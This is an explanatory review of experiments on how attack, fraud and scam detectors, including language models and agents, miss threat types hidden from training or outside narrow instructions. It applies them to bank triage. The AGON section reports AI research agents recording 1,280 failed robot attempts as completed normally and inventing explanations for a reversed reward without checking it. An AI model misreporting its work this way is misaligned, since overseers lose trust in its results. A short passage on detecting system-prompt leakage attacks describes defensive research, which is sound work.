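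The clearest result concerns path traversal, in which an attacker uses sequences such as "../" to read private files outside the folder a website is supposed to serve. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to detect attacks, escalated 99.8 percent of a set of path traversal requests when its training data included this type of attack, and 55.4 percent when it did not. An n-gram model, which is simpler and based on short sequences of characters, fell from 97.3 percent to 2.1 percent. Because the test requests were the same in both cases, the drop cannot be explained just by path traversal being harder to detect than other attacks.

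The table shows the share of each family that a model escalated when that family was hidden. The traversal figure comes from a larger set of requests. The anomaly detector learned only from harmless requests, and the researchers used Jev and Clef without training them.

| Hidden family | ModernBERT | N-gram model | Anomaly detector | Jev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 98% | 88% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
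| Path traversal | 56% | 3% | 46% | 99% | 98% |
| Command execution (running commands on the server) | 98% | 86% | 56% | 98% | 98% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | 94% | 68% | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Log4Shell (a 2021 flaw in logging software) | 82% | 36% | 60% | 100% | 99% |
| XML external entities (abusing software that reads XML) | 100% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Shellshock (a 2014 flaw in a command program) | 100% | 91% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

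ModernBERT did well on five of the seven hidden families, so training on known attacks does not always blind a detector to other kinds. But when Kisielewicz and colleagues trained it ten times with the same data and settings, the share of hidden traversal requests it escalated varied by chance from 50 to 81 percent. On known families, every run escalated at least 98.4 percent. A company that trained and tested its detector once would not know whether it had a good version or a bad one.

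Escalating uncertain cases would not help much either, because ModernBERT was confidently wrong about many of the hidden traversal requests, as expected from the closed-world argument. Depending on the run, it gave between 37 and 60 percent of them less than a 5 percent probability of being an attack, assuming attacks and harmless requests are equally common.

Results for network traffic are even less favourable. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, hid each of six families of network attack in turn from four supervised detectors, with the false-alarm rate limited to 1 percent. All four caught at least 99.9 percent of attacks from known families, but their average recall on hidden families was 76, 40, 26 and 23 percent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best and two neural networks did worst, the reverse of the result for new typologies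 in Project Hertha. Anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap. When Zaro repeated the test for three of the detectors, training them on earlier traffic and testing them on later traffic, as in real use, recall on hidden families fell by another 3 to 8 percentage points.

Hiding a family of attacks from a detector sometimes barely reduces its ability to catch them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) concerns attacks that trick a language model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions. When the researchers hid each of four attack families in turn, their detector still caught 99.98 percent of the hidden attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same narrow goal, which may be why the detector could recognise one after learning the others.

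### General models and attacks they may already know

Jev and Clef, in the last two columns of the table, escalated at least 97.6 percent of the requests in each attack family. These commercial models, released by TypeSafe and Cloudflare in September and October 2026, read a text and answer a question about it with a probability. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked them whether each request was an attempt to attack or abuse the application. The researchers named no attack family in the question and gave the models no examples.

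Hiding a family did not change which requests Jev and Clef escalated, because the researchers had not fitted either model to the known families. Both models detected these seven families very well, but the results do not show how well they would detect an unfamiliar one. The attack strings are public, and Shellshock and Log4Shell have been famous for years, so both models may well have learned about all seven families in training. Neither company has published a full account of its training data.

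Kisielewicz and colleagues tried to get around this with T0, a language model trained before anyone had disclosed Log4Shell. They could not use it because, in a preliminary check, it rated ordinary attacks as less suspicious than harmless requests. Their better option was to test recent exploits, which are working attacks on specific flaws. Only nine of the exploits in their collection concerned flaws published after Jev's release, and Jev escalated all nine. Clef escalated four of the five published after its own release. The results are encouraging, but nine out of nine is compatible with a true recall as low as 66 percent, and all nine exploits belonged to known classes of attack.

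A larger test used 423 exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026. Jev escalated 98 percent of them, Qwen2.5-7B escalated 82 percent, and ModernBERT, trained on the seven older families, escalated 68 percent. Qwen, a small general language model released in September 2024, had probably not seen the exploits, since all those with a known publication date came out after it did.

Exploits that bypass a login were the hardest for most models to detect. Jev escalated 86 percent of these, Qwen 31 percent and ModernBERT 15 percent. Such a request often contains nothing suspicious, and only someone who knows the state of the application can tell whether it is legitimate. A bank has the same difficulty with the refund scheme, since each refund looks ordinary by itself.

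Unlike the language models' knowledge, the rules in the test had a clear date. One version of the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely available set of rules for blocking web attacks, dates from June 2021, six months before the disclosure of Log4Shell. With its normal settings, this version blocked every Log4Shell attack that arrived in an ordinary field of a request, because the attack happened to use the same notation as certain shell commands that an existing rule covered. When the researchers moved the attack to a request's headers, which that rule does not check, the same version blocked only 2 percent.

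General models do not always beat trained ones. On a collection of web requests from 2007, Jev escalated only 10 percent of the LDAP injection family, while ModernBERT, trained without seeing that family, escalated all of it. The harmless requests in this collection are artificial, and Jev rated 92 percent of them as more likely than not to be attacks, so the attacks hardly stood out. Most of the attack families also contain an unusual run of encoded spaces, which gave the trained models an easy clue. A bank could have the same trouble with a general model if many of its honest customers do things that look suspicious elsewhere, such as sending cash abroad every week.

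*Jev-IDS* (2026) found that Jev and Google's Gemini had lower recall on network attacks of types absent from the labelled examples. Overall, Jev caught 62 to 75 percent of these attacks and Gemini 68 to 72 percent, depending on the number of examples. In one category, in which an outsider gains a local user's access to a computer, Jev caught at most 26 percent of the new attacks and Gemini at most 7 percent when they had examples of other attacks. A random forest with examples caught at least 91 percent of all the new attacks, but raised many more false alarms.

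General models have a clearer advantage on scam messages. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* that general language models did better on unfamiliar scams than BERT, an older and smaller language model they had trained on labelled messages. Even the best general models they tested, which date from 2024, were right only about 65 percent of the time when labelling messages as scam, clean or uncertain.

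### What the detectors recognised

A detector can have high recall on a hidden type without recognising the harm, because it may be responding to something else that the harmful cases have in common. To check for this, Kisielewicz and colleagues made "benign twins" of 62 exploit requests by replacing the attack in each with a legitimate value, such as a search term or a file name, and leaving the rest unchanged. A detector that responds only to the attack should escalate the original and close its twin.

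| Model | Exploit requests escalated | Benign twins escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 37% |
| Clef | 98% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 67% | 1% |

Jev's threshold allowed it to escalate 5 percent of normal browsing traffic, but it escalated 37 percent of the twins. The exploits came from security scanner templates, whose requests have an unusual shape, with administrators' addresses and random strings of characters. Part of Jev's high recall on exploits therefore came from the shape of the requests. Jev also responded to the attacks themselves, since it gave every exploit a higher score than its twin. Qwen had lower recall but separated exploits from twins much better at its threshold.

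The problem became much worse when the researchers added older exploits to the training data, as a company might do to prepare for new ones. ModernBERT then escalated 99 percent of the recent exploits, but also 89 percent of the benign twins. The detectors had mostly learned what a scanner's requests look like. After the same training, a test model that could see only the format of a request, not the values where most of these attacks were hidden, escalated 93 percent of the recent exploits.

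A similar accident explains some of the n-gram model's success in the main experiment. The program that prepared the attacks had encoded characters such as parentheses in a way that browsers rarely do. This encoding was common in several families but not in path traversal. After the researchers decoded all the requests and retrained the n-gram model, it escalated 15 percent of the hidden cross-site scripting, down from 88 percent. ModernBERT's results barely changed.

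Synthetic bank data could contain accidental clues of this kind too. In Project Hertha, the researchers used one simulation to add all ten laundering typologies to the artificial payments. If the simulation left a trace that the harmless accounts lacked, a model could have used it to detect typologies that were absent from its training data. The BIS Innovation Hub reports no test with benign twins, so its figures for new typologies may be somewhat too high.

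### Hidden types of scam

The experiment closest to a test of an LLM agent concerns smartphone scams. *ORACLE* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a person's activity across apps and tries to warn of a scam before it is complete. The agent keeps a record of the people and accounts the user has dealt with, along with written tips about how scams develop. To test it, Gao and colleagues scattered the steps of real scams, taken from police reports, among logs of everyday phone use. The resulting histories cover 15 days on average.

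The researchers hid 3 of the 12 scam types and retrained the agent on the other nine. The hidden types were fake customer service for online orders, fake shops or services, and fake sales of items in computer games. In one version of the test, the agent's memory and tips stayed fixed. In the other, the agent could update them using a fifth of the cases of each hidden type, and the researchers tested it on the rest. The underlying model did not change in either version.

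| Scam types | Scams detected | False alerts | Average point of first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 64.2% | 13.9% | 46.1% of the way through |
| Hidden types, memory unchanged | 48.7% | 22.4% | 58.2% |
| Hidden types, memory updated | 56.4% | 18.1% | 51.3% |

(The average in the last column counts a scam that the agent never detected as 100 percent.)

With its memory unchanged, the agent missed more scams, warned later and raised more false alerts. At its previous false-alarm rate, it would probably have missed even more scams. Updating the memory and tips reversed about half of the decline on each measure without retraining. This supports the idea that an agent can learn a new scheme quickly from written descriptions. But a fifth of all cases is a large supply to learn from. Investigators would have had far fewer in the earlier example of a bank that flagged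 only 5 percent of a new scheme's cases.

Like Project Hertha, the experiment compares hidden types with different known types, so some of the drop in performance may occur because the hidden scams are harder to detect. The underlying language model may also have learned about fake shops and fake customer service before Gao and colleagues hid those types. General models did well on the full set of 12 types without training for the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 detected 73.4 percent of the scams, compared with 63.8 percent for the trained agent. It also raised slightly fewer false alerts, although its first warnings came later.

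In *LOKI*, Paudel and Stringhini (2025) worked on the earlier step of finding scam websites for a detector to examine. Their model predicts from a search query what share of the results will be scams. In their example, a search for "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites among 20 results, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2. They hid each of five categories in turn: shopping, money and cryptocurrency, gambling and adult sites, pharmacies, and pets.

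For the hidden categories, 12 to 30 percent of the websites returned by the model's preferred queries were scams. The best possible choice of queries would have returned 19 to 39 percent, so the model achieved roughly 60 to 90 percent of the maximum. Words typical of scams in one category were not always as useful for finding scams in another. Among queries about pharmacies, those containing words typical of pharmacy scams returned 23 percent scam sites, while those containing words typical of gambling and adult scams returned only 14 percent.

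Paudel and Stringhini do not report how the model would have done with the hidden category included in its training, so the effect of hiding it is unknown. A separate classifier, trained on scam sites of all categories, identified which websites were scams. So only the queries were new, and any kind of scam site the classifier missed would have counted as harmless. Starting from 1,663 known scam sites, the complete system later found 52,493 more that the classifier labelled as scams. This is useful to a security company, but the searches covered categories already in the original collection, so the number doesn't measure how well the system finds new kinds of scam.

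### Why a hidden old type is only a stand-in

The experiments show that fitting a detector to known types can make it miss other types that it could easily have learned to catch. The traversal result is the strongest evidence, because detection of the same requests fell from almost certain to only slightly more likely than not when that type was hidden from the detector. The loss ranges from almost none to almost total, and recall on known types does not predict it. Learning from known types can still be much better than learning from none, as the anomaly detector's poor results in Project Hertha show.

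It is harder to say how well any of these systems would detect a truly new threat, because researchers can hide only types that somebody has already recognised, described and collected. Threats that are very hard to recognise are less likely to have been collected, so the hidden types are probably easier to detect than the average new threat. People also tend to choose what a system records after they know which attacks matter, so a hidden attack may leave clear traces in the data, while a new one may depend on something that nobody thought to record.

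Hiding a type of threat also makes the training data unrealistically clean. In the experiments on web and network attacks, the researchers removed every example of the hidden family from the training data. A bank cannot remove a scheme it has not recognised, so its supervised detector also learns from past cases of the scheme that were mislabelled as legitimate. That detector may learn to ignore the scheme and do worse than one that has never seen it.

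Criminals widen the gap further, because someone designing a new laundering scheme today may know what banks look for and avoid it. The people who wrote the traversal attacks were not trying to evade ModernBERT.

The tests are too harsh in one respect. Removing a whole family leaves the detector no closely related attacks to learn from, whereas many real threats are variants of known ones, as were many of the software flaws exploited in 2022. A detector that has learned path traversal would probably catch most new ways of writing a traversal attack. Recall on a hidden family therefore likely underestimates recall on variants and overestimates it on schemes without precedent.

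The experiments also hid few types of threat, which limits what their results can show. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested more than 7,000 hidden attacks, but these came from only seven families, and testing more attacks from those families would provide little evidence about an eighth. ModernBERT averaged about 90 percent across the seven, ranging from 56 to 100 percent. Project Hertha and *ORACLE* each hid only three types. None of these experiments gave the same cases to human investigators. With the same records and the same few seconds per case, they might have missed many of the same threats.

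## Experiments on what people and models miss when told what to look for

A narrow instruction can make a person or a model miss things they know how to recognise. The misses resemble those of a detector that lacks knowledge of a threat because that type was removed from its training data. Psychologists have studied the effect of narrow instructions on people since the 1970s, and researchers have begun to test language models in similar ways. Most of what people and models overlooked in these experiments was easy to recognise for anyone looking for it, but lay outside what they had been asked to look for. Missing it is a different problem from failing to recognise a threat that no one has seen before.

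### People who are busy with something else

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, analysed the responses of 192 people who watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer was told to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the players, in view for five seconds. The experimenters then asked viewers whether they had noticed anything unusual, followed by more direct questions, and finally whether they had seen the woman or the gorilla. Of these viewers, 46 percent had not noticed. In an earlier experiment with a similar video, people who simply watched without counting always saw the woman. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something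 else.

Viewers missed the event more often when the task was harder. Of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, 45 percent noticed it, compared with 64 percent of those who kept one count. Viewers also noticed the gorilla more often when it resembled the players they were watching. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of those watching the black team noticed it, compared with 27 percent of those watching the white team. By analogy, a reviewer looking for money mules may be more likely to notice a variant of the mule scheme than another kind of fraud, although shirt colour is a much simpler sort of resemblance.

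Experts miss things as well. In 2013, Drew and colleagues put an image of a gorilla into lung scans that radiologists were searching for nodules, small lumps that can be cancer. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) missed it, according to Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023). None of the novices saw it. An article in National Geographic argued that this narrow focus is what makes expert radiologists useful. That defence is reasonable for a gorilla, which is medically irrelevant, but weaker if the radiologist misses a disease.

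It is less convincing for the medical cases in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). When asked to rule out a melanoma, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. The SEC's examiners were in a similar position when they checked Madoff's firm for front-running. In another study, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average.

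The scan study also shows that a list helps reviewers find what is on it, though they miss more of what it leaves out. Naming the lesion raised detection from 65 percent of patients to about 93 percent, so a reviewer with no typologies would probably miss many ordinary frauds.

Hults and colleagues are cautious about the cause of such errors because most of the 14 articles they found on inattentional blindness in medicine did not clearly separate it from other reasons for missing something. In some studies, the participants had reason to expect the object. The distinction matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Standard tests of attention and reasoning barely predict who will notice an unexpected object, so hiring people who score well on them would not help much. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by someone with different expectations or goals.

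A more basic criticism is that people may see more than they report. For *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested about 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared beside the cross. Afterwards, 29 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. But when those people had to say whether the line had been on the left or the right, 64 percent chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This would happen if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. Further experiments, in which some participants were shown no extra object, found that people as a group were reluctant to say they had noticed something.

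In some cases of inattentional blindness, therefore, people notice something but don't report it. In triage, a reviewer who half-notices something odd and closes the case leaves the same record as one who saw nothing.

### Students who had hypotheses to test

Fraud investigators work more with records than with moving images, and one small experiment is closer to their work. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

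The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for the students without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in probability. If 30 percent of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, the same ratio would mean that 67 percent of those without hypotheses did. With only 33 students in the comparison, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

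Critics objected in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that a picture of a gorilla has nothing to do with scientific discovery, just as a meteorologist loses little by missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they had designed the experiment as a homage to the basketball video. The critics are right that missing the gorilla doesn't matter scientifically, but the students with hypotheses often didn't plot the data, and a plot can reveal many things that do matter.

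Both groups received an open question, but adding "anything else?" after three specific tasks did not make up for the narrow focus. An agent's prompt that lists twenty typologies and ends with a request to report anything else suspicious could have the same weakness.

### Targets that hardly ever appear

People also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people affected. Targets are often even rarer in real work. *Use-inspired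 basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and want stronger evidence before they report a target. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms, so the extra misses come partly from greater caution and not from a loss of skill. In some experiments, a motor habit may also cause some of the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who repeatedly answer "absent" begin to do so too quickly. A bank reviewer who closes case after case with one click could easily fall into the same habit.

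The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on the answers, but it also increased false alarms.

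An LLM agent could reduce this problem for human reviewers by removing harmless cases first. In the earlier example of an agent that filters an anomaly detector's alerts, reviewers find a real threat in about one case in eight instead of one in two hundred. That should keep them more alert, though they never see any threats the agent closes by mistake. The agent itself may be less prone to the effect if it starts each case with no memory of the harmless ones before it.

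### Models asked about a single finding

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow instruction makes language models leave out things they would otherwise report. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each pairing one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight more dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest) or free air below the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel.

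Four models received each scenario with three different instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A stricter one told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and an open one asked for all clinically significant findings. Shin defines the gap for a scenario as

gap = reported under the open instruction − reported under the narrow instruction

where each term is 1 if the model mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. Only scenarios in which the model mentions the finding under the open instruction count towards a model's gap, so the measure leaves out findings that the model cannot recognise at all.

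Shin then ran 24 of the scenarios on three larger models. The table shows how often each model mentioned the dangerous finding. All seven models mentioned it in nearly every case under the open instruction.

| Model | Scenarios | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% | 0% |
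| GPT-5 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 0–9% | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% | 83–96% |

(The ranges for the last two models cover both narrow instructions.)

In a repeat of the test, the four smaller models completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91 percent of scenarios, so anyone who graded only the work-up would have seen little wrong.

Size does not explain the differences, since GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version. The ability to reason at length before answering did not help GPT-5 either, although GPT-5 used up its output allowance on reasoning so often that only 9 scenarios remained for the work-up comparison and 21 for the strict one.

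Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. In one answer it reported "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told it not to mention other findings or give any safety warning, and that doing so would count as failure. It still reported the dangerous finding in 96 percent of scenarios. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers in training, but only the developers could check this.

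The models mentioned hazards more often when they were more striking. In 36 driving scenarios, the four smaller models had to report the status of the vehicle ahead while there was a separate danger, such as a child entering the road. They mentioned the danger in 58 to 97 percent of cases. Signs of money laundering are seldom as dramatic as a child in the road, so the radiology figures are probably the better guide for a bank.

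The length of the answer also seemed to matter. In 24 radiology scenarios, replacing the open request with a single question about the nodule cut reporting of the dangerous finding from 100 percent to almost zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88 percent of cases, but the OpenAI models still never mentioned it. An agent that may return only a label and one sentence of explanation has little room to mention anything else.

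### The same test with pictures

Shin also made a version of the gorilla experiment for models that can read images. It used 12 pictures, mostly chest X-rays, with either a yellow star or a faint disc added on the left or right side. Shin told the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial".

While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two smaller Claude models mentioned it in about half of the images. Given the other instruction, the four models reported it in 79 to 96 percent of images. But that instruction practically told the models that something artificial might be there, so a plain request to describe the image would have been a fairer comparison.

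The wider instruction also led to false alarms. On 11 of the original pictures with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36 percent of the time, whereas no model did so while counting ribs. Shin's calculations show that the models could still tell pictures with an added object from those without. But if a bank broadened its agent's instructions, some of the extra escalations could be false alarms.

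Shin compares the models with the radiologists who missed the gorilla, many of whom had looked straight at it. The two groups had different images and tasks, so comparing their figures cannot show whether people or models are better at noticing such things.

### Whether the models merely obeyed

A model told to mention only the nodule is following instructions when it leaves out everything else, so the zeros for the strict instruction are weak evidence that models failed to notice other findings. The request for a detailed work-up is a better test because it doesn't forbid mentioning anything. A radiologist who received it would normally be expected to mention a collapsed lung too. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists usually have to report incidental findings, even though many turn out to need no action and cause unnecessary worry.

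Shin replies that obedience is not a rival explanation, because an instruction causes the omission in both cases. People miss the gorilla because an experimenter told them to count passes. This reply is persuasive about the consequences, since the patient is in danger whatever the reason for the omission.

Shin's experiment is less persuasive as evidence that models resemble people. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers directly whether a gorilla had walked across the screen, and nearly half still said they hadn't noticed one. Shin gave the models the open instruction in a separate request rather than as a follow-up to the narrow answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that left out the collapsed lung would have mentioned it when asked. A model that would have mentioned it was following instructions, while one that wouldn't have has a problem closer to the viewers' failure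 to notice the gorilla.

Obedience would be the better explanation for a bank, because rewriting a prompt is much cheaper than replacing a model. The near-perfect results under the open instruction support the view that an agent's task can limit it more than its ability does. But each text was short and had only two important facts, and an agent reading a file of 4,000 transactions could overlook far more under any instruction.

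The dangerous findings were also familiar ones, such as collapsed lungs, which medical textbooks cover and the models had read about. The banking equivalent of Shin's test would be to check whether an agent looking for mule activity in an account also mentions obvious signs of stolen cards. An agent that passed could still miss a scheme that nobody has described, because an open instruction only lets it report what it recognises.

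### How far to trust the figures

Shin, the paper's only author, built the scenarios from a small set of templates, so 64 scenarios contain only eight different dangerous findings. Two language models judged the answers, and in the main tests they read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned the dangerous finding in 19 to 20 percent of cases, about twice the original rate. Some findings counted as omitted in the original test may therefore have appeared after the cutoff, but the gap is still very large.

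The models' age is another reason for caution. Shin ran the tests in June 2026, but GPT-4o and its smaller version date from 2024, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The newest of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than the rest, but one model from one developer is not enough evidence that the problem is disappearing. In the courier test described earlier, the results of the newer GPT-6 Astra also depended heavily on the wording of the task.

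### A second reader

Shin also tested a remedy, in which a second model checks the first model's report. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 scenarios and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each report alongside the original description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases.

A reader that flags every report would also score 24 out of 24, so Shin ran the same process on 24 similar scenarios with no dangerous finding. The second reader raised false alerts in three of them, but none reported a nonexistent emergency. One alert challenged the report's classification of the nodule and its recommended follow-up, and the other two were about statements missing from the report.

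Three out of 24 is 12.5 percent. At the bank in the earlier table, that rate would produce about 1,240 false alerts from 9,900 harmless cases, two and a half times what its reviewers can handle. The rate could be very different for bank records, but catching every omission is not enough if there are too many false alerts to review.

It is also unclear how much the second reader added beyond its wider question, because the first models had reported nearly every dangerous finding themselves when given the open instruction. A second reader makes most sense where the first has to keep to a fixed format, as an agent filling in a standard form does.

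A second reader can have the same weaknesses as the first. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe a research system in which some AI agents run experiments and others audit the plans, code and results. In one robotics project, the trained robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as completed normally. Sun and colleagues class this "anomaly blindness" among the failures that no agent in the system can notice. Their account comes from using the system, without a controlled comparison, so it does not show how common the failure is or whether better instructions to the auditors would have prevented it.

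### Patterns that are not there

The same research agents sometimes explained away strange results. In one case, a programming error had reversed the reward in a search procedure, so the procedure chose the worst option at every step. When asked why it performed badly, the agent offered a plausible theory about how the procedure explored its options, but never checked the reward values.

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency with number series. The title comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find. Ishikawa and colleagues gave five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and told them to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed one except for a single number that was off by one, and others were random. An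 answer was successful if it described a rule that fitted the numbers or, for the random series and those with an error, if it said that the series was random.

| Type of series | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal steps, one number off by one | 16% | 52% | 57% | 63% | 21% |
| Random, always increasing | 7% | 66% | 56% | 44% | 4% |
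| Random | 8% | 52% | 43% | 31% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 never gave an acceptable answer for a random series such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. The three models that reason before answering did much better than the other two, but even the best of them failed on nearly half of the random series. The models could have tested any proposed rule against the five numbers in the series.

The question invited the error by assuming there was a regularity to explain. All the models received the same prompt, so the results cannot show whether the errors came from a weakness in the models or from the leading question. OpenAI's o3 judged all the answers, including its own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

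An agent that must name a typology faces the same kind of leading question. Suppose the five people who paid the student in May really were friends pooling their savings for bitcoin. The agent will probably still answer "money mule", and it can cite the new account, the five senders and the quick transfer in support. The series with one wrong number are an even closer parallel, because the rule fits almost every number and the model has to notice the exception.

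Forcing the agent to choose a match could hide a new threat. In the refund scheme, the agent might choose the typology for refund abuse, which explains part of what happened. If it escalates the case, the wrong label may do little harm, as with the first diagnosis of West Nile virus. But if the bank regards refund abuse as the shop's problem, the agent will close the case and give a confident explanation. It would be better to prompt the agent to say first whether any typology fits, and then which facts the closest one doesn't explain. The agent could then report that the student keeps receiving refunds without ever having bought anything.

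## Experiments with language models investigating cases

Unlike the models in Shin's experiment, a triage agent has to find the important facts in a large set of records, and often has to decide which records to fetch. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test this with well-known attacks and laundering schemes. They can't show how well an agent would recognise a new threat, but an agent that investigates known threats badly is unlikely to do better with new ones.

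### Judging one transaction at a time

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) could tell if individual transactions in simulated bank data were part of a laundering scheme. Each prompt described the accounts within two steps of the sender and the payments between them. The main test set had 1,251 laundering transactions and 2,502 normal ones, so a system that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3 percent.

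The models' precision was between 31.6 and 34.1 percent. Without worked examples in the prompt, six of the seven models caught at least 97.8 percent of the laundering, but only by flagging nearly everything. After the researchers weighted the results to match the full data, in which about one transaction in 800 is laundering, precision was still no better than it would be if everything were flagged.

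However, the prompts contained an unfilled placeholder where the transaction's identifier should have been, so the model had to guess which of the listed payments to judge. In 324 of the 3,753 cases, the list did not include the right payment. A model that noticed a laundering pattern somewhere among several hundred payments and answered "suspicious" may have been right about the pattern. Nitarach and colleagues disclose the flaw and have released corrected prompts, but have not yet tested a model on them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to recognise laundering.

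Two supervised models detected 57 percent of the laundering with 85 percent precision. They had the advantage of being given the transaction to judge, and their input included ready-made counts of five of the eight laundering patterns in the data.

The language models' explanations are not a reliable way to check their verdicts. Nitarach and colleagues searched 1,000 records of the models' reasoning for mentions of payment network features, typology names and specific warning signs. All three appeared in 84.5 percent of the records with a correct verdict, but also in 56.2 percent of those with a wrong one. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B called a normal transaction suspicious because of a "dominant hub" with "structured repeated amounts and tight transaction timing", a description that would also fit a company paying its staff.

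### Closing a case when in doubt

The models flagged far too many transactions, so Nitarach and colleagues tried to reduce the number. One added instruction explained what payroll looks like and told the model to answer "not suspicious" unless it found a specific sign of one of the eight typologies. This mostly made the models flag fewer transactions of every kind, both suspicious and normal. On the main test set, one model's recall fell by 23 percentage points, while the share of normal transactions it flagged fell by about 28 points. For a second model, both figures fell by 6 to 7 points.

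The researchers tried a stricter rule on three stronger models, using 22 cases of each of the eight typologies and 22 normal cases. The model had to state its confidence, and low confidence forced a verdict of "benign". Otherwise, it could flag a case only if at least three of four conditions held:

- two specific features match one typology
- there is evidence beyond a single busy account
- the model has medium or high confidence in one typology
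- the model has ruled out plausible legitimate explanations

The numbers of flagged cases in the table follow from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Laundering flagged, plain prompt | Normal flagged, plain prompt | Laundering flagged, strict rule | Normal flagged, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 158 of 176 | 20 of 22 | 63 of 176 | 7 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 134 of 176 | 19 of 22 | 41 of 176 | 1 of 22 |
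| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 167 of 176 | 21 of 22 | 125 of 176 | 10 of 22 |

With the plain prompt, all three models had a precision of 88 or 89 percent, about the same as flagging every case would have given, because 176 of the 198 cases were laundering. The strict rule cut DeepSeek's recall from 90 to 36 percent, but the model still flagged 32 percent of the normal cases, so it was hardly better at distinguishing laundering from normal cases. Gemini improved more, with few false alarms but low recall. A bank that can review only 5 percent of its harmless cases might accept that low recall, although 22 normal cases are too few to measure a false-alarm rate well.

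The strict rule would work badly for a scheme that is new to the list. Such a scheme has no typology to match, so it fails the first condition and probably the third. If it fails both, it can meet at most two of the four, and the model has to call it benign however suspicious it looks. Nitarach and colleagues call this version of the prompt "abstain", although abstaining would mean passing the case to a person.

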